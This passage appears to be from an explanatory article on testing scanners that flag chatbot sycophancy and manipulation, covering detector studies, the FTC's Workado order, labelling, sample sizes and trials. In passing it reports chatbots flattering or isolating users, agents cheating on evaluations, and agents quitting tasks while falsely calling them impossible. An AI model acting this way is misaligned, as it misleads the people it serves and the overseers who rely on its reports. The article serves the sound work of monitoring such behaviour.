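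Pangram, another commercial detector, did far better in a test at the University of Chicago. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and had four AI models write matching ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on the model. The paper isn't peer-reviewed, but Jabarian and Imas declare no financial interest in the result.

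Pangram did worse when the AI text was harder to recognise. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors. Pangram again flagged no human writing, this time in 495 passages, and caught every AI passage written from a basic prompt, so a test with only basic prompts would have given it a perfect score. When the AI models had five samples of an author's work to imitate, Pangram missed 10% of their passages overall and 25% of those in scientific writing.

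Testing a transcript scanner is harder than running either of these studies because there is no simple way to establish whether a chatbot manipulated someone. Jabarian and Imas could be sure that a person had written some passages because of their dates, and that an AI had written others because they had asked it to.

### What the FTC requires of Workado

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order. The company may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), in the form proposed that April, defines this as tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The evidence must also be recent and plentiful enough.

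Workado has to keep the records an outsider would need to check its evidence. These include the test protocol, the test data, the table of right and wrong verdicts, and a record of any steps the company took to keep its training texts out of the test. It must also keep any results and complaints that cast doubt on a claim, and its reasons for thinking that the test texts resemble what customers submit, which is where the 98.3% claim failed.

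The order binds only Workado and covers only detectors of AI-generated content, so the makers of transcript scanners don't have to follow it. It is still a sensible standard for them, because some also rely on research that didn't test their product. YourAIGuard's developer, for example, names a paper about a method whose current version differs from the extension. Is My AI Alive? uses definitions that researchers tested with a different model.

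### The claim, the version and the cut-off

A tester should start by writing down what the tool is supposed to detect, and for whom. A good claim might be, "This scanner flags replies that praise a user's plan without naming any of its risks, for adults who paste in English-language chats about personal decisions." If that claim were false, a few careful readers could show it. A claim like "detects manipulation" is much harder to test, because the maker can always reply that the readers had a different kind of manipulation in mind.

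Medical researchers have a standard list of what to report about tests that use AI, called STARD-AI. Its developers consulted more than 240 people and added or changed 18 items in an older guideline (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). Under *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, researchers report who the test is for, how much expertise they need, and whether the test data reflect how common the condition is among those people. They also report their funding and commercial interests, and where they registered the study. Registering a plan in advance makes it harder to run ten tests and publish only the best one. STARD-AI covers only reporting, so a badly designed study can still comply if the researchers disclose its flaws.

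The tester then freezes the tool, recording its version number, any judge model and instructions it uses, and the cut-off score at which it raises a flag. The cut-off can greatly affect how much a tool misses. Originality.ai, another detector in the Chicago study, had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every genre when Claude Opus 4 had written the AI passages, meaning it nearly always scored them higher than the human passages. But 37% of the AI passages scored below 0.5, so the tool missed them when the cut-off was set there.

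Jabarian and Imas also report results at the best cut-off for each genre, which they worked out from the same passages they were testing. For Pangram, the best cut-off was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. This is a reasonable way to compare what detectors could achieve, but users can't know these cut-offs in advance, so the results at a fixed cut-off are closer to what they would get.

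The plan should also cover how to count results that aren't a clear yes or no. Pangram sometimes labels a text "Mixed", and Epoch AI counted this as a miss when an AI had written the whole passage. Counting it as a catch would have lowered Pangram's miss rate on imitated writing from 10.1% to 6.1%. A transcript scanner may return "unsure", time out or reject a chat for being too long. A tester who decides how to count these cases after seeing the results may be tempted to choose whichever rule makes the tool look better.

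### Choosing the conversations

The test needs bad conversations from at least two sources. Models with planted faults can supply plenty of them, along with matching chats from the original model, but the faults may be unusually obvious. Conversations from documented cases of harm, such as Allan Brooks's, are realistic but scarce, and the people involved have to agree to their use. A tester should report results for the two groups separately, because if a scanner catches 95% of planted flattery and 50% of real flattery, an average would hide the difference.

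How the tester finds the bad chats also affects the scanner's measured sensitivity. When a behaviour is rare, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests running a broad scanner first and having people review what it flags. The paper comes from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several other organisations. Reviewing only the flagged chats saves a lot of reading, but if the scanner under test misses the same bad chats as the broad one, its sensitivity will look better than it is. Planted faults and users' own reports of harm avoid this problem because they don't depend on a scanner.

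Researchers should choose the harmless conversations as carefully as the bad ones, because recipe requests are too easy. The harmless set should include warm support, fiction about sentient machines, and role-play in which a chatbot says cruel or dishonest things because the user asked for a villain. A chatbot does nothing wrong when it tells a grieving man, "I'm so sorry about your dad. Is there someone who could sit with you tonight?", but it may when it tells him, "You don't need your sister for this, you've got me." A scanner that merely counts affectionate phrases could easily flag both replies or neither, so pairs like this are a good test of whether a scanner does more.

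To show that a tool works in another language, a study needs harmful chats in that language as well as harmless ones. For example, a tool that uses a list of English phrases will never flag a chat in Polish, so its specificity in Polish is 100% even though it misses every harmful chat.

A convincing study would report the false alarm rate for each kind of chat, so that readers can work out the rate that applies to them. Adding many difficult chats to the test raises the overall rate above what users would experience. Suppose a scanner wrongly flags 8% of harmless fiction and 1% of other harmless chats. If fiction makes up a quarter of the harmless chats in the test, the overall rate is 2.75%. If it makes up only 5% of the harmless chats users scan, the rate they experience is 1.35%. For a novelist who scans only fiction, the rate is 8%.

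### Labels and a hidden test set

People then have to decide which conversations contain the fault. Dubois and colleagues recommend several raters for anything subjective, preferably people who don't know what the scanner found or what the researchers hope to find. The raters in this study also shouldn't know whether a chat came from a faulty model. They need the written definition and whatever else the claim depends on, such as the business plan the chatbot praised.

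The number of raters depends on how vague the definition is. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, a single expert's sycophancy ratings had a reliability of only 0.184. A standard formula, Spearman-Brown, predicts the reliability R of an average of k raters from the reliability r of one:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Three such experts would reach only 0.40, and it would take 18 to reach 0.80. Few toolmakers can afford 18 experts, so an easier question makes more sense. People should agree much more often on whether a reply names any risks than on how sycophantic it is.

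Raters will still disagree about some chats. The tester should put these in a separate "unclear" group rather than drop them, and report how the scanner scored them.

A scanner's maker should never see the final test set. Makers normally develop a scanner by looking at its mistakes and fixing them, which is fine as long as they then test it on different transcripts. Dubois and colleagues illustrate the development stage with a scanner that detects when AI agents refuse cybersecurity tasks. It achieved an almost perfect F1 of 0.998 on 400 samples. They noticed that some models had abandoned tasks while claiming they were impossible, so they broadened the definition of refusal and ran the scanner on the same set again. The change was sensible, but the second run can't show how well the scanner would do on new transcripts, because the researchers had already used that set to revise it.

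A scanner's underlying language model may have been trained on the test, even if the scanner's maker hasn't seen it. For example, the AuditBench training chats are public, so later models may have been trained on them. A tester can reduce this risk by sending new opening messages to the faulty models and keeping the replies private.

### How many conversations are enough

Dubois and colleagues list the right size for a validation set as an open question. In their example, they chose to label a quarter of the dataset. That rule is easy to follow, but it makes the test's precision depend on how many transcripts someone has. The number of bad cases matters more than the share of the dataset labeled, and basic statistics gives a reasonable starting point for choosing that number.

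To estimate sensitivity, a tester needs roughly this many bad conversations:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the sensitivity the tester expects, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the tester needs 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 140 cases. If the sensitivity turns out to be lower, the same margin requires more cases, about 245 at 80% and 325 at 70%.

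These numbers apply to each fault separately. If a tool claims to detect five faults and the 140 cases include 28 of each, the margin for any one fault is about 11 points. Reporting only the overall figure can also hide a weakness. For example, a tool might catch 106 of 112 chats in which the chatbot flatters the user, but only 6 of 28 in which it leaves out something important. Its overall sensitivity would be 80%, even though it missed nearly four in five of the omissions.

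Measuring false alarms takes many more chats, because a useful scanner should produce very few. If the true false alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing none in n harmless chats is (1 − f)ⁿ. For large n, this chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, which makes 3/n a reasonable upper limit on the true rate when a study finds no false alarms. A scanner that raises none in 300 harmless chats could therefore still have a true rate of about 1%, and one that raises none in 3,000 could have a rate of about 0.1%.

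Even 3,000 chats are not quite enough for the most demanding use, which is scanning ordinary chats. For half of its flags to be right there, the scanner in the earlier example could wrongly flag at most about 0.08% of harmless chats. To show that, a tester would need to run it on around 3,750 harmless chats without a single false alarm. A tester could use far fewer for a tool meant only for worried users.

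### Why 10,000 messages may not be 10,000 cases

All of these calculations assume that the cases are independent, but messages from one person usually aren't. The same user tends to discuss the same subjects with the same chatbot, so a scanner that misclassifies one of their messages will probably misclassify others. For example, 500 chats from someone who writes science fiction every evening may mostly test how well the scanner handles science fiction.

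Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of cases from each person, and ρ measures how alike one person's cases are, from 0 (no more alike than cases from different people) to 1 (identical). Suppose 30 volunteers supply 100 harmless chats each, and ρ is 0.1. The 3,000 chats then provide about as much information as 275 independent ones. If the scanner raises no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1.1%, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 chats were independent.

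Collecting more messages from the same people soon stops helping. Moore and colleagues had 391,562 messages from 19 users. If each user had contributed equally and the correlation between a scanner's errors on the same user's messages (ρ) were 0.1, those messages would provide only as much information about the scanner's errors as about 190 independent ones. They could still describe what happened to those 19 people, but they would be a weak basis for predicting how a scanner would do with the next thousand.

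Epoch AI points out the same limitation in its own test. Its 495 human passages came from 99 authors, five from each. If the passages were independent, Pangram's lack of false alarms would mean a true false-alarm rate below about 0.6%. If all five passages by an author always got the same verdict, the test would have only 99 independent cases, and the rate could be as high as 3%. The true rate is presumably somewhere in between.

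The easiest design is to take one chat from each of many people. If that isn't possible, the tester should calculate the margin of error by treating each person, rather than each chat, as a unit. It would also be better to plant faults using several models that flatter in different ways, because 140 chats with one flattering model mostly test whether the scanner can catch that model.

### What the scanner has to beat

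A scanner's high score means little if something free does just as well. The tester should compare the scanner with three alternatives on the same chats. The first is a search for a few phrases such as "brilliant" and "absolutely right". The second is an ordinary chatbot asked a plain question, such as "Does this reply praise the plan without naming any risks?" The third is a group of people like the scanner's intended users, who read the chats without help.

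The phrase list may do surprisingly badly. Dubois and colleagues first searched for refusals using the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases but missed clear refusals that used other words, and they needed a language model to find the rest. A plain instruction to a chatbot could be harder to beat. If a scanner catches 126 of 140 bad chats and the plain instruction catches 123, the difference is too small to support a claim that the scanner is more accurate, though its maker could still advertise convenience.

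These comparisons are fair only if each method has about the same false alarm rate, since any method can catch more bad chats by flagging more chats overall. Jabarian and Imas use what they call a policy cap. They choose a tolerable false alarm rate, such as 0.5%, then adjust every detector to meet it and compare how much AI text each one misses. A tester could do the same with scanners, adjusting them on a separate set of chats.

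A good judging model can be given much more than a plain instruction. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a tool that looks for AI agents cheating on tests. CAISI gives the judging models a definition of each kind of cheating, examples of what does and doesn't count, and the intended solution to the task. Several models then rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports the cases that average 5 or more. A consumer scanner could copy most of this, but it would have no intended solution to work from when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave her job.

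CAISI later contributed lessons from this work to the joint paper, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. The joint paper's methods are meant for researchers who have thousands of transcripts and can read the flagged ones themselves. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes free software that AISI built with Meridian Labs for this kind of analysis. The software can run a scanner over a large set of transcripts and compare the results with human labels. This would save a small developer a lot of programming, but the developer would still need good labels.

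### When to test again

Dubois and colleagues recommend revalidating the whole scanner when the judging model changes. This takes fairly little work if the tester has kept the labelled chats, since only the scanner has to run again. The tester should report both the overall score and how many individual verdicts changed.

Checking the scanner on a new chatbot takes more work, because the old chats don't show how the new one writes. A scanner that learned to recognise GPT-4o's gushing praise might miss subtler flattery from a later model. The tester needs to collect and label new conversations, though a smaller sample may be enough to show whether performance has dropped.

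The FTC's order has a similar effect on Workado, because it requires the company to have timely evidence each time it repeats a claim. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* interprets this as requiring the company to repeat its tests and keep up with newer models. A scanner's maker could at least list the test date, the tool's version and the chatbots tested beside any accuracy figure. Users could then see that a result from two years ago might no longer apply.

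### Do users decide better?

To find out whether the scanner's verdicts help users, as well as whether they are right, a tester would have to run a randomised trial. Participants could talk to a chatbot about a realistic decision, such as how to invest a small sum that they get to keep. The chatbot would give some participants good advice and others bad advice in a flattering way. One group would have no scanner, a second would see the scanner's flags, and a third would get reminders to pause at random moments, as many as the second group got flags.

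The main result should be what people decide, not whether they found the scanner helpful or trusted the chatbot less. If 40% of people without a scanner follow the bad advice, a trial would need about 355 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30% among those with one, and about 1,470 to detect a fall to 35%.

The trial also has to count people who reject good advice because of a false alarm. Suppose flags cut the share of users who follow bad advice by 10 percentage points and raise the share who reject good advice by 2 points. The 2-point rise would occur if the scanner wrongly flagged 5% of harmless chats and two in five users who saw those flags rejected the advice as a result. Among 1,000 worried users, 200 of whom received bad advice, the scanner would prevent 20 bad decisions and cause 16. Among 100,000 ordinary chats, 100 of which contain bad advice, it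 would prevent 10 and cause about 2,000.

The same trial results could therefore justify offering the scanner to worried users but not running it automatically for everyone. The decision also depends on how serious each outcome is, because falling into a delusion is far worse than ignoring a good tip about savings. But a tester who reported only the 10-point improvement would omit most of what happened to ordinary users.

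Directly measuring a 2-point rise in the share of people who reject good advice, from 10% to 12%, would take nearly 4,000 people in each group. Researchers could instead estimate the rise with fewer participants by deliberately showing some of them a false alarm, counting how many follow it, and combining that result with the false alarm rate from the accuracy study. They would have to tell these participants the truth afterwards, and they shouldn't use this method with advice about medication or suicide.

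### Cost, privacy and small developers

Paying people to read the chats will probably cost far more than running the scanner. Pangram's fee in the Chicago study averaged about 2 cents per passage. If three people each spend ten minutes on every chat, labelling 140 bad chats and 140 similar harmless ones takes 140 hours in total, which costs £2,100 at £15 an hour.

Labelling 3,000 ordinary chats in the same way would cost £22,500, but a tester can avoid most of that cost. If the scanner flags 30 of them, the tester knows without any labelling that it raised at most 30 false alarms. Raters could then read the 30 flagged chats mixed with 100 unflagged ones, so that they can't guess which are which. That takes another 65 hours and brings the total to about £3,100. A randomised trial would cost more, since paying 1,065 people for half an hour each comes to about £8,000 before other expenses.

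Privacy is a harder problem, because people's chats can contain their health problems, their arguments and the names of friends who never agreed to take part. For the ordinary group, the study can use public collections such as WildChat, which has a million ChatGPT conversations, instead of gathering new ones. For sensitive chats, it is best if an independent tester holds them and the maker supplies the scanner. This protects the people in the chats and keeps the test set hidden from the maker.

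That arrangement doesn't work for a scanner that runs on the maker's server, because the tester would have to send the chats there. The maker could promise to delete them, but the tester would have to trust the maker and should probably use new chats for the next test. Deleting private conversations also conflicts somewhat with keeping the evidence for an accuracy claim, which the FTC requires Workado to do. A reasonable compromise would be to store the chats securely and let only approved reviewers see them, provided the people in them had agreed to it.

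Some of the scanners described earlier have only a handful of users, and it would be unreasonable to expect their makers to run a trial with a thousand people. Strict requirements could also leave the field to large AI companies, which have more money but also an interest in how their own chatbots score. But a small team can do basic testing. The students in Norway measured their model on academic and non-academic text and kept their training data out of the test. They published the disappointing results along with the good ones, so Workado, which was charging up to $49 a month, could have read them.

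A reasonable minimum for a small developer would be to:

- state one narrow claim, and record the version and cut-off before testing
- run the scanner on about 3,000 ordinary chats from many different people, and publish how many it flags
- test it on about 140 chats with the main fault and a similar number of difficult harmless ones, which people other than the maker have labelled without seeing the scores
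- compare it with a phrase list and a plain instruction to a chatbot
- publish the four counts of right and wrong verdicts, with the date

A developer who can't afford such a study can still make a smaller claim, such as "highlights these 40 phrases", which needs no accuracy study if users can see the list. Developers who charge professionals or claim to protect vulnerable people should go further, using a hidden test set, documented cases of harm and eventually a trial.

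Developers could also share the cost. A university or non-profit could maintain one hidden collection of labelled chats and test any scanner a developer submits. Jabarian and Imas propose something similar for detectors of AI-written text, with regular public audits like bank stress tests. Users could then directly compare scanners with the same narrow claim, which they can't do now.

| What the maker claims | Evidence needed |
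|---|---|
| "This reply contains unwarranted praise" | Blind labels from several readers who have seen whatever was praised |
| "This chat has drifted" | Labels that compare early and late replies, with harmless changes of subject included |
| "This chat is manipulative" | Blind labels under a written definition, with information about the user's situation, and tests on documented harms |
| "The chatbot is lying" | Cases with independent evidence of what the model represented as true |
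| "This model is misaligned" | Many conversations under varied conditions, compared with a model without the fault |
| "There is a 72% chance of manipulation" | Proof that about 72% of chats with that score are manipulative, among people like the user |
| "No problems found" | Sensitivity for each fault covered, and a list of what the tool doesn't check |
| "This tool protects you" | A randomised trial that counts both bad advice followed and good advice rejected |
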